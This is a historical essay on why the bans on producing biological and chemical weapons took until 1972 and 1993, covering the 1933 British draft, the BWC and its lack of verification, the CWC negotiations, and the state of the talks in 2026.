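Before 1939, opposition to gas probably limited the size of arsenals. According to Chambers, the American military obtained no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937, even though the Senate had refused to approve the Protocol and the Chemical Warfare Service argued that possessing gas was the best deterrent. The British army neglected gas, and the government defended research mainly as protection against other countries. In a 1932 speech reproduced by Langworth, Churchill told Parliament that Britain should study gas only enough to avoid a hopeless disadvantage.

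It is uncertain how much of this was due to the Protocol. The American pause began in the year of the Washington treaty, three years before Geneva, when governments were cutting most military spending. Price and Tannenwald's argument is more persuasive for the longer term. A weapon that an army may use only in reply is hard to include in ordinary war plans, and a general with a limited budget will usually prefer one he can use on the first day. The pledge thus made gas marginal in military planning but left armies a reason to keep it for retaliation. Once war looked likely, that reason was enough to justify huge programmes.

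The stocks outlasted the war. The victors seized Germany's, including its nerve agents, and dumped much of the world's surplus at sea. Maskell puts the amount dumped at hundreds of thousands of tonnes, perhaps a million. The United States and the Soviet Union then built new arsenals, with nerve agents among their main weapons. The United States joined the Protocol in 1975 without having to give up any of its chemical weapons. When the Chemical Weapons Convention later required declarations, the United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of agent and Russia about 40,000. Together that was a little over half the weight of gas used in the First World War, but much of it was far more lethal.

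## Why did a production ban on biological weapons take until 1972?

In 1932 and 1933, governments at Geneva discussed a draft treaty that would have outlawed much of the gas that armies stockpiled in the 1930s and 1940s. They were meeting at the general disarmament conference, which opened in February 1932. The delegates of 1925 had left it the questions they could not settle. The Treaty of Versailles had banned gas production only for Germany, but this conference tried to stop every state from preparing for gas or germ warfare.

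### The attempt of 1932 and 1933

In November 1932 the conference's steering committee, the Bureau, sent a list of questions to a special committee of experts from ten countries, which did not include Germany or the Soviet Union. One of the French members was André Mayer, the chemist whose advice had counted against the trade ban in 1925. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) contains the questions and answers. The Bureau asked whether states could ban things that were useful only for chemical warfare, how they should treat things that also had peaceful uses, and whether inspecting chemical factories would have any practical value.

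The experts found very little that was useful only for chemical warfare. Most gas shells of the First World War were ordinary shells with a different filling. Shells designed for gas could also carry smoke, which remained legal, and armies fired them from ordinary guns. A ban on gas masks would not have helped much, because many industries used masks and an army attacking with shells or bombs did not need them. The experts thought a treaty could limit the weight of poison that armed forces kept for testing protective equipment, but governments could avoid the limit by handing the tests to private firms.

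The Bureau had also outlined two ways to supervise production. Under the first, a treaty would limit each state's chemical output or stocks, so that no state had a much greater capacity for gas warfare than another. This would have restricted ordinary industry in peacetime. Under the second, states could make, import and store whatever they liked, as long as they did not intend to use it for chemical warfare. Somebody would then have had to judge each government's intentions. The Bureau suggested that abnormally large output, abnormal stocks and government interference in the management of production might reveal an intention to wage chemical warfare.

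The second system contained what lawyers now call the general purpose criterion, which bans a substance based on a state's purpose in holding it rather than on a fixed list. *Contributions from the 1925 Geneva Protocol to the BTWC* (2025), a set of speaking notes on Zanders's website, The Trench, traces the criterion to this period (BTWC is another abbreviation for the BWC). The delegates of 1925 had tried and failed to draw a line between civilian and military chemicals. The criterion made that line unnecessary and also covered compounds that nobody had yet discovered.

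Britain put an early version of it into a complete draft disarmament treaty on 16 March 1933. According to Hansard (1933), the conference voted unanimously on 27 March to use this draft as the basis for its discussions. The British delegation then noticed that it had copied an outdated version of the chapter on chemical warfare, and replaced it a month later. The League of Nations' *Corrigendum to Document Conf. D.157* (1933) gives the new text, in which Article 51 banned "all preparations for chemical, incendiary or bacterial warfare" in peace and war. Under Article 52, states could not make, trade or possess anything suited exclusively to chemical or incendiary warfare, apart from small quantities for research and protective tests. They could have materials that also had peaceful uses, unless they intended to use them as chemical weapons. For example, a government could have kept a tank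 of chlorine for bleaching cloth, but not for filling shells.

The test of intent applied only to chemicals. For germ warfare, the draft banned preparations in general and the training of troops, but it did not define which cultures or equipment a state had to give up.

The draft also went further than the Protocol on use. It prohibited using chemical, incendiary or bacterial weapons against any state, member or not, in any war "whatever its character". A victim of an illegal attack could retaliate with chemical or incendiary weapons but not with bacterial ones. The Netherlands had taken a similar position in its 1930 reservation to the Protocol.

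### Inspection, penalties and Germany's departure

The replacement chapter provided for much more checking of use than of production. If a state reported a gas attack, a commission would investigate at once, and a permanent disarmament commission could send its own people to the accused country. If a state complained that another was preparing for gas warfare, the permanent commission would examine the complaint, but the chapter did not provide for regular factory inspections. It also set no penalties, although the special committee had discussed them.

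France wanted regular supervision and firm guarantees of action against violators before it reduced its own forces. Britain was reluctant to promise such action in advance. This disagreement over security had worried Sosnkowski in 1925, and it concerned all weapons, not just gas.

The rules on gas and germs were also only one part of a much larger bargain. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) proposed limiting Germany and France to 200,000 troops each in their home territories, tanks to 16 tons, and each of the leading air powers to 500 military aircraft. It would also have abolished bombing from the air, "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions".

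Germany, now under Hitler, left the conference in October 1933 after a dispute about its right to the same armaments as other powers. *British proposals at the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (2016), a post on a naval history blog, says this effectively ended the effort, though the talks continued into 1934. The dispute over German armaments therefore also ended the proposed ban on preparing for germ warfare. A separate treaty on gas and germ weapons might have survived, but governments would still have had to decide who could inspect their chemical factories.

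### From 1945 to 1968

After 1945 nuclear weapons dominated disarmament talks. In 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include lethal chemical and biological weapons as well as atomic ones. This kept chemical and biological weapons on the agenda but tied them to the much harder subject of nuclear weapons. The United States' position in 1952 had the same effect, since it held that any ban had to come with disarmament and effective safeguards.

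From 1959 the great powers discussed "general and complete disarmament", a plan to abolish nearly all weapons in stages. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each presented a version that included chemical and biological weapons. Neither version could take effect until the two governments agreed on inspecting each other's missiles, bombers and armies. As in 1933, a ban on biological weapons had to wait for agreement on other weapons and forces. The Protocol did not prevent the United States from running an offensive biological programme from 1943 to 1969, or the Soviet Union from continuing the one it had started in the 1920s.

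West Germany was the exception. In October 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that it would not manufacture nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise became part of the agreements that allowed the country to rearm and join NATO, and an agency of its West European allies was responsible for checking it. The agreements exempted chemicals in amounts no greater than peaceful civilian needs, so they too relied on a version of the general purpose criterion. As in 1919, Germany accepted a production ban that the main powers did not apply to themselves, but this time it got something in return. The promise covered only manufacture, so the United States could keep its own chemical weapons on West German soil.

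The superpowers made more progress when they took one subject at a time. They agreed on a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 and on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. With the second treaty finished, the disarmament committee in Geneva had time for a new subject.

### Britain's proposal and Nixon's decision

In August 1968 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. It considered the Protocol inadequate but thought that a new treaty covering both types of weapon would take too long. Several armies held chemical weapons and valued them as a deterrent, so those governments would want proof that their rivals had destroyed theirs. Armies had rarely used biological weapons in war, and few generals relied on them. Britain argued that states could risk giving up biological weapons without being able to check on each other.

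Nixon's announcement of 25 November 1969 gave the proposal much more weight. He renounced biological weapons, even in retaliation for a biological attack, and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Nixon did not make any of this conditional on Soviet action.

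The reasons were largely military. Disease takes days to develop, so it is of little use to troops who need to stop an attack quickly. Its effects depend on the weather, and an epidemic can spread to the attacker's own soldiers or allies, as Sosnkowski had warned in 1925. The United States could also deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. And because germ weapons were cheap compared with nuclear ones, poorer countries might learn from American research how to threaten the United States.

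That last reason would have made little sense if the weapons had been useless. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over very large areas. Nixon gave up a weapon that might have worked but that his country did not need and did not want others to have. He also faced political pressure after heavy criticism of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and after a 1968 nerve agent test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep. He kept American chemical weapons for retaliation.

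The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned states opposed separating biological from chemical weapons, because a treaty on biological weapons alone might make chemical weapons look acceptable. In March 1971, for reasons that are still unclear, the Soviet bloc changed its position and presented its own draft on biological weapons and toxins. On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical texts, and the states that had wanted a joint treaty received a promise of further talks on chemical weapons. The BWC opened for signature eight months later, less than four years after the British proposal.

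### What the BWC took from the Protocol

The BWC has only fifteen articles and was written as an addition to the Protocol. Its preamble reaffirms the Protocol and describes the use of biological weapons as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The table compares how the two treaties and the unsuccessful 1933 draft dealt with biological weapons.

| | Protocol, 1925 | British draft, April 1933 | BWC, 1972 |
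|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Banned between members | Banned against any state | Left to the Protocol |
| Making and holding | Allowed | All preparations banned | Banned unless peaceful purposes justify it |
| Retaliation with germs | Allowed under many members' reservations | Banned | Impossible without breaking the ban on possession |
| Complaints | No procedure | Permanent disarmament commission | UN Security Council |

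In Article I, the main promise, members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies the type and the quantity. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. The Trench's notes trace this structure of agent, delivery system and special equipment back to Article 171 of the Versailles treaty.

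Article I is a more practical version of the 1933 test. The British draft required an accuser to show what a government intended to do with its materials, while under Article I the accuser only has to show that their type or quantity has no peaceful justification. A laboratory can keep a small anthrax culture to test a vaccine, but a state would struggle to explain a tonne of it. The Bureau had suggested something similar in 1932 when it listed abnormal stocks as possible evidence of intent.

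The criterion works less well for defensive research, because a scientist may have to make a dangerous agent to study protection against it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects of this kind, one of which involved building a germ bomblet to a Soviet design. The government called the work defensive, but several lawyers replied that the treaty's ban on biological munitions has no exception for defence.

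Article I of the BWC does not mention use because the negotiators relied on the Protocol to ban it. Members confirmed at a review conference in 1996 that using biological weapons would also violate the BWC. Under Article VIII, nothing in the BWC limits or detracts from a state's obligations under the Protocol, so no government could argue that the newer treaty had replaced the older one. But the article left the reservations to the Protocol in place.

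In Article IX of the BWC, members recognised the goal of banning chemical weapons and promised to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement. The article set no deadline and no penalty for failure, and agreement took another two decades. Still, every member had formally accepted that a chemical weapons ban remained to be negotiated, whereas the Geneva Protocol contained no promise to negotiate about production.

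### A treaty without inspectors

The quick agreement left the BWC without inspectors or an organisation that could employ them. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use directly, but the negotiators removed the provision.

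The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors during the Cold War. Western governments also doubted that inspectors could find a weapons programme that might fit inside one building, and some thought inspections were unnecessary because the weapons had limited value.

The Soviet government greatly expanded its secret programme at about the time it signed the treaty. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme employed up to 65,000 people at several hundred sites, and its scientists turned smallpox, plague, anthrax and other diseases into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed between 65 and 100 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect the site.

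Defectors revealed much more from the late 1980s, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1992 Russia agreed to visits by British and American experts. One of them, David Kelly, concluded that the arrangement had produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991 but had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the programme. In 2021 the US State Department still believed that Russia had an offensive programme.

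Inspections might have exposed all this sooner, but the Soviet Union would hardly have signed a treaty that provided for them, so the alternative in 1972 was probably no treaty. Inspectors also need time and strong backing. Iraq, which had signed the BWC in 1972 but not ratified it, began turning anthrax and other agents into weapons around 1985. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors with far-reaching powers took four years to get Iraq to admit this.

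The treaty's defenders point out that few countries followed the Soviet example. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, argues that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared, and that the BWC deserves a major part of the credit. That is plausible, since no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons. But the military drawbacks that influenced Nixon would have discouraged other governments even without a treaty.

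### The failed protocol of 2001

Members first tried to make up for the lack of inspections by sharing information voluntarily. Since 1987 they have been supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks, but only slightly more than half do.

A more serious attempt began in 1991, when a group of experts examined 21 possible ways to check compliance. From 1995 another group negotiated a binding protocol to the BWC, and in March 2001 its chairman presented a 210-page draft. The draft would have created an organisation to send inspectors on regular visits to declared sites and investigate suspicious ones. Members still disagreed about export controls and about how much the inspectors should see.

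In July 2001 the administration of President George W. Bush rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. It argued that the protocol would harm American security and commercial interests without improving compliance. Critics, including Meselson, thought the rejection undermined efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons. The worry about trade secrets, which Wilson had raised in 1919, was now an argument against inspecting drug companies. The talks collapsed, and members did not formally return to verification for 21 years.

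### The talks in late 2026

In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven subjects. CBW Events (2025) reports that the members encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, and that delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft when its December 2025 session closed.

The group met again in February and August 2026. It works by consensus, so any one country can block the result. Iran and Russia had both raised objections in the months before the August session. At that session the chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that governments might fall behind such advances.

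By the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the agreed parts bind nobody unless the group adopts the whole report. Even if it does, inspections would not start soon, because the text on verification mostly describes what a further working group should discuss. During the August session the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding". The more concrete proposals would create one body to review scientific developments and another to help members cooperate on the peaceful uses of biology.

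NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers among the most contested subjects. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to remain free to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons. The Trench's notes connect this dispute with the arms trade conference of 1925, where countries without a chemical industry objected to losing their supply. Those countries wanted the weapons themselves, whereas BWC members today say they want the technology only for peaceful purposes.

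The working group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its results are due to go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that a few delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would be better. He considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, because investigating alleged use would fall within its scope and it has no article on peaceful cooperation to argue about.

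## Why did the chemical weapons ban take until 1993?

The BWC obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and in 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies presented a draft treaty modelled on it. The draft banned making and stockpiling chemical weapons and required states to destroy the ones they had. Like the BWC, it did not provide for inspectors.

Western governments had accepted a ban without inspections for germ weapons but not for gas, because a state that hid some of its gas could have gained a real military advantage. Bernauer (1990) advises some scepticism about this argument in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute. Military leaders were reluctant to give up chemical weapons, and a government that demanded inspections its rival was sure to refuse could keep its stocks without openly opposing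 a ban.

### Drafts and superpower talks, 1972 to 1983

Japan tried to get around the inspection problem in 1974. It proposed that states aim for a total ban but leave some chemicals out until they had agreed on how to check them. Britain followed in 1976 with a draft that included on-site inspections but did not clearly define a chemical weapon.

Meanwhile, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev launched a joint initiative at their 1974 summit to find a common position, and their negotiators met from 1976 to 1980. They agreed that a treaty should ban development, production and stockpiling together, which ended most talk of a partial ban. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the talks also produced several ideas that later went into the CWC, including controls on precursors, the ingredients of chemical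 weapons.

Soviet military secrecy blocked a full agreement. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union reported that a member of the planned treaty could ask to inspect a site in another country, but the Soviet Union insisted that the other country could refuse. It wanted each state to rely mainly on its own means of checking. It did not acknowledge having chemical weapons until 1987. The talks stopped in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged relations.

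The main work then moved to the forty-member disarmament conference in Geneva, which set up a working group on chemical weapons in March 1980. For four years the group could only discuss what a treaty should contain. The Conference on Disarmament's *Decision on the re-establishment of an ad hoc subsidiary body* (1984) instructed the group to start "the full and complete process of negotiations", though not yet the final drafting.

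The Soviet Union had made its first real concession in 1982, when it accepted regular inspections of the destruction of stocks and of the one small plant each state would be allowed for making the most toxic chemicals for research. It still refused inspections of ordinary chemical factories and mandatory inspections on demand.

### The American draft of 1984

Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of the ban in Geneva on 18 April 1984. It allowed a member to demand an inspection of another member's military or government sites at 48 hours' notice, and the other state could not refuse. The demand had to go through a panel of five countries that included both superpowers. For other sites, a weaker procedure allowed the state to refuse, because the US Constitution protects private owners against unreasonable searches.

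The Soviet Union dismissed the draft at once, according to a timeline by the Federation of American Scientists. One Soviet objection was that the draft was unfair, because Soviet factories belonged to the state and would have been open to inspection, while most American factories were private. In 1986 the United States extended the stricter rule to private plants that supplied its government. The Soviet Union wanted the rule to cover every private plant, including those that American companies owned abroad.

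Despite this dispute, the American draft shaped the treaty. In 1984 the conference agreed on the structure of a joint draft, known as the "rolling text", which included many of the American provisions. Delegates revised it each year and kept what they had already agreed, so they did not have to start again whenever relations between Washington and Moscow worsened.

### New weapons and stocks for retaliation

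The United States was preparing to make new chemical weapons while asking other countries to give theirs up. It had made none since 1969, and parts of its stock had deteriorated. The Army wanted binary weapons, which hold two less toxic chemicals separately and mix them on the way to the target to form a nerve agent. They are safer to store and transport than ordinary gas shells.

President Ronald Reagan's administration argued that American forces needed binary weapons to deter a Soviet gas attack, and that building them would push Moscow to accept inspections. Congress refused to fund the weapons for years, then approved the money in 1985 on condition that the Army destroy its older chemical weapons. Final assembly of the first shells began in December 1987.

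The Soviet bloc complained that the programme would make it harder to define chemical weapons and to check compliance with a ban. Bernauer finds that the programme had only a limited effect on the talks. It is also hard to show that the programme helped, because Bernauer attributes the later Soviet concessions mainly to political change inside the Soviet bloc.

France wanted to keep a stock of chemical weapons even under a treaty. The draft treaty gave states ten years to destroy their weapons, and France feared that countries with small stocks would run out while the superpowers still had plenty. In 1987 it proposed that every member could hold 1,000 to 2,000 tons until the last two years of this period, and that members with none could make them. Most other delegations objected, and President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988. The proposal rested on the same reasoning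 as the old reservations to the Protocol, that a country needs chemical weapons to deter others from using them.

### The Soviet Union accepts inspectors

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gave up the secrecy in stages. In January 1986 he offered to declare the country's production plants and destroy its stocks under international supervision. In early 1987 the Soviet Union admitted that it had chemical weapons, announced that it had stopped making them, and agreed to let inspectors visit its storage sites once a treaty was in force.

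In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections at short notice. A British compromise had made this easier by letting a state offer alternatives to full access, such as samples from around a plant, but the Soviet Union accepted the stricter American version.

That October the Soviet Union displayed chemical munitions to representatives of 51 states at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga. In December it said its stock was no more than 50,000 tons. NATO estimates had usually been higher, reaching 300,000 tons and in some cases 700,000, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly lowered its own estimate to around 50,000. Soviet secrecy had probably led Western planners to overestimate the Soviet threat several times over, and that threat was the main military argument for binary weapons.

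Once the Soviet objections were resolved, negotiators turned to private industry. A pesticide factory may use chemicals that are also precursors of nerve agents, so inspectors would have to visit companies that had nothing to do with weapons. These companies worried about their trade secrets and the extra cost.

In the 1920s the American chemical industry had helped to stop the United States from ratifying the Protocol. But in October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90 per cent of American production, supported the planned treaty. It asked for confidential information to be protected and opposed expanding the proposed routine checks. Many governments then tested the inspection procedures at plants in their own countries. In September 1989 industry representatives from around the world endorsed a ban at a conference in Canberra. The industry's support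 removed a likely source of opposition when governments later took the treaty to their parliaments.

### Iraq's gas attacks and the UN investigators

During these negotiations, Iraq used gas on a scale not seen for decades. It had invaded Iran in September 1980, and the first reports of gas date from 1981. From 1984, Iraq used it heavily to stop large Iranian offensives. Both countries belonged to the Protocol. Iraq had joined with the two standard reservations, so it could lawfully use gas against Iran only if Iran had used it first. Iraq sometimes claimed that Iran had, and at other times denied using gas at all.

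The Protocol gave nobody the task of checking such claims, but the UN had begun to develop a way to do it. In December 1980 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate several alleged attacks. The United States accused Soviet-backed forces of spreading toxins called "yellow rain" in Laos and Cambodia, and Soviet troops of using chemical weapons in Afghanistan. The UN experts could not enter any of these countries, so they interviewed alleged victims and witnesses in Pakistan and Thailand. Their reports were inconclusive. Meselson and other scientists later argued that the yellow spots attributed to the toxins were bee droppings.

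In 1982 the Assembly adopted a French-backed resolution asking the Secretary-General to be ready for further investigations and to keep a list of experts and laboratories. The Soviet bloc voted against it. Opponents argued that the UN was not a party to the Protocol and investigations would draw the Secretary-General into political disputes. The Assembly did not support his role by consensus until 1987.

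UN investigations worked better in the Iran-Iraq War because Iran wanted the investigators to come. In March 1984 they confirmed the use of mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun. By the end of the war the experts had produced eight conclusive reports, though the early ones did not name the attacker.

The Security Council responded mildly. On 21 March 1986, after an experts' report that month, the Council's president issued a statement condemning Iraqi forces by name, so Bernauer is not quite right that the Council did not react to the report. The statement carried no penalty, and the attacks continued for two more years. The Council passed its first resolution specifically on chemical weapons in May 1988. It did not threaten sanctions for future use until 26 August, six days after the ceasefire. As with Italy in 1936, the major powers had other priorities. France and the Soviet Union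 were selling Iraq arms, and the United States feared an Iranian victory.

### Halabja and the Paris conference

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped gas on Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured. By common estimates, the attack killed 3,200 to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. Iraq also used gas against Kurdish villages in its campaign against rebels and refused to let a UN team investigate. Like Egypt in Yemen, Iraq could argue that the Protocol did not cover a civil war.

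The war gave other countries a reason to acquire gas. Iranian officials hinted in 1987 that they might produce it, though Iran later renounced the idea. UNODA estimates that about 25 states were developing chemical weapons capabilities by the 1970s and 1980s. Bernauer warns that most such claims came from intelligence services and that nobody could verify them.

From 1985, several Western and neutral countries met as the Australia Group to coordinate export controls on chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons. Many developing countries objected that these controls would hold back their industries and leave chemical weapons with the states that already had them.

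Reagan proposed an international conference to strengthen the Protocol, and France, as its depositary, held one in Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989. The 149 participating states unanimously condemned the use of chemical weapons, reaffirmed the Protocol, called for an early total ban, and supported the Secretary-General's investigations. To make sure all the important states came, the organisers had agreed in advance not to accuse Iraq, so the final declaration did not name it. Some Arab states argued that they could not give up chemical weapons while Israel had nuclear ones, but the major powers kept this link out of the declaration.

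The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium credits Iraq's use of gas with speeding up the negotiations at the end of the 1980s. The timing only partly supports this, because the main Soviet concessions came before Halabja and many delegations were disappointed with the progress made in 1989, after the Paris conference. But the war had shown that the ban on use could fail even when investigators had established the facts. The spread of chemical weapons to smaller states also gave the superpowers a stronger interest in a ban that covered every country.

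### The last obstacles, 1989 to 1992

The United States still wanted to keep some gas. In September 1989 Bush, now president, offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stock within eight years of a treaty taking effect, if the Soviet Union joined. The United States would destroy the rest by the tenth year, but only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Bernauer estimates this remainder at 500 to 800 tons. One hostile government could therefore have stayed out and given the United States a reason to keep the remainder indefinitely.

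The Soviet Union proposed that it and the United States stop producing chemical weapons and give up any use of them, even in retaliation. The United States refused to stop production. It also reportedly considered asking for the right to keep making binary weapons after the treaty took effect, although most delegations had rejected a similar French idea.

On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each, with inspections on both sides. The agreement never entered into force, but the United States stopped producing binary weapons that year. The Soviet Union could not have carried out large reductions quickly. It had built a destruction plant at Chapayevsk, but local people feared pollution, and in 1989 the government decided to use it only for training.

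On 13 May 1991 Bush removed the remaining obstacles. He announced that once the convention was in force the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation. He also dropped the condition on destroying the last 2 per cent of American stocks and promised to destroy all of them within ten years. American forces had just defeated Iraq, which had a large chemical arsenal, without using gas. The Cold War was ending too, so the army had less need to prepare for a Soviet gas attack in Europe. The United States could still answer a gas attack with other weapons. Its armed forces had decided they could do without chemical weapons, as they had with germ weapons when Nixon renounced those in 1969.

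In July 1991, however, the United States and three allies proposed weaker inspections than the American draft of 1984 had. The inspected state would have more time and more control over what inspectors saw. Once the Soviet Union had agreed to strict inspections, American officials had to consider what foreign inspectors might learn at American military sites and companies.

According to a 1992 Conference on Disarmament paper, "a real sense of urgency" had developed only since the previous year. In August 1992 Adolf von Wagner, the German ambassador who chaired the negotiations, presented a compromise text that governments had to accept or reject as a whole, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. China and Pakistan were among the countries that had wanted changes. The conference adopted the text on 3 September.

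According to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, 130 states signed the treaty within two days of its opening in Paris in January 1993. It took effect in April 1997 with 87 members. Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985, partly credits the end of the Cold War for the treaty in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (2022).

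### How the CWC repairs the Protocol

The CWC closes most of the gaps that governments had found in the Protocol:

| Subject | Protocol, 1925 | CWC, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the use ban | In war, between members | "Never under any circumstances" |
| Reservations | Common, including a right to retaliate | None to the treaty's articles |
| Making and holding | Allowed | Banned |
| Existing stocks | Not covered | Destruction within 10 years, or 15 with an extension |
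| Definition | None | Toxic chemicals and precursors without a permitted purpose |
| Tear gas | Disputed | Banned as a method of warfare, allowed for police |
| Verification | None | Declarations and inspections |
| Responsible body | None | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

A member may not use gas against a state outside the treaty, against rebels, or in reply to a gas attack. Under these rules, Iraq could not have justified its attacks by accusing Iran of using gas first or by calling those on the Kurds an internal matter.

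The definition uses the general purpose criterion from the 1930s, and Walker considers its inclusion one of the negotiators' main achievements. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but these do not limit the ban. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the lists, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon.

Herbicides remain a weak point in the treaty. Bothe (2011) explains in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* that the treaty's definition includes toxic effects on people and animals but not on plants. The treaty mentions a ban on herbicides in warfare only in its preamble.

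Within 30 days of joining, each member has to declare its weapons, its production plants and its plans for destroying them. OPCW inspectors check these declarations and watch the destruction. They also visit commercial plants that handle the listed chemicals, with stricter rules for the chemicals that are closest to weapons.

If a member suspects a hidden programme, it can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but it can protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see. Three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can also stop a request they consider abusive. No member used this procedure in the treaty's first 25 years. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the member that requested it and help the accused state.

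The OPCW has verified the destruction of about 72,300 tonnes of declared chemical agent, the last of it in the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years after the final deadline. But declarations can be false. Syria joined in 2013 and declared 26 sites, yet its government hid weapons and continued to use gas. In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and they suspect about 100 more sites (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August Syria destroyed 42 munitions (FCDO, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). In Ukraine, laboratories working for the OPCW have found the tear gas CS in samples from the front since 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the inspectors had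 no mandate to establish where the grenades came from. A Ukrainian investigation with OPCW assistance attributed a September 2024 attack to Russian forces (Quell, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, 2026). Russia denies using chemical weapons, and its envoy claimed that the report relied on a fabricated social media post (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the EU called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Reuters, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The organisation is also short of money because members, particularly the United States, have not paid their dues on time, and its director-general has warned that it may have to curtail its work in Syria (Homeland Security News Wire, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

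## Did the use ban bring the fuller bans closer or delay them?

The CWC came 67 years after the Protocol, and we can't know when it would have come without it. The Protocol may have brought abolition closer by making these weapons illegal to use and shameful to own long before anyone could abolish them. It may have delayed abolition by making it respectable to keep stocks for retaliation and letting governments tell the public that they had dealt with gas. Or it may have mattered little, because the fuller bans depended on workable inspections and better relations between the great powers.

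### How the Protocol may have helped

*The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Zanders, 2015) makes the most ambitious claim, that governments could not legally restrict anything else about these weapons until they had banned their use. A draft resolution from June 1925 supports this, describing an export ban as "of no effect until all nations undertook to abstain from their use". While gas was a lawful weapon, a government had no clear reason to treat a shipment of it differently from a shipment of rifles.

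Weapons bans do not always have to start with a ban on use. The naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and a treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, although no treaty had outlawed the use of either. The argument for banning use first is stronger for chemicals, because the general purpose criterion separates lawful from unlawful chlorine by what the owner intends to do with it. The criterion works only if chemical warfare is an unlawful purpose, and The Trench credits the Protocol with providing this legal foundation. But negotiators can ban use and production in the same treaty, as Britain proposed in 1933 and as the CWC eventually did, so the production ban did not require a use ban 67 years earlier.

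Zanders also thinks that the Protocol made gas marginal to military planning. A government that had promised not to use gas first found spending on it harder to justify, and Zanders considers this a core reason disarmament later became possible. If this effect was real, it was slow to appear. Zanders himself writes in the 2015 article that the share of independent countries with an offensive chemical programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War, fourteen years after the Protocol.

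There is better evidence that the Protocol helped restart the talks in the 1960s. SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) gives three reasons for the revival: the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, scientists' alarm at advances in microbiology, and a search for modest disarmament steps that could ease Cold War tension. The Protocol gave Hungary an existing rule to cite when it raised Vietnam at the UN in November 1966. Without it, Hungary could still have complained, but it would have had to argue from older and vaguer rules. The debate continued the next year, and in July 1968 Britain proposed the treaty that became the BWC.

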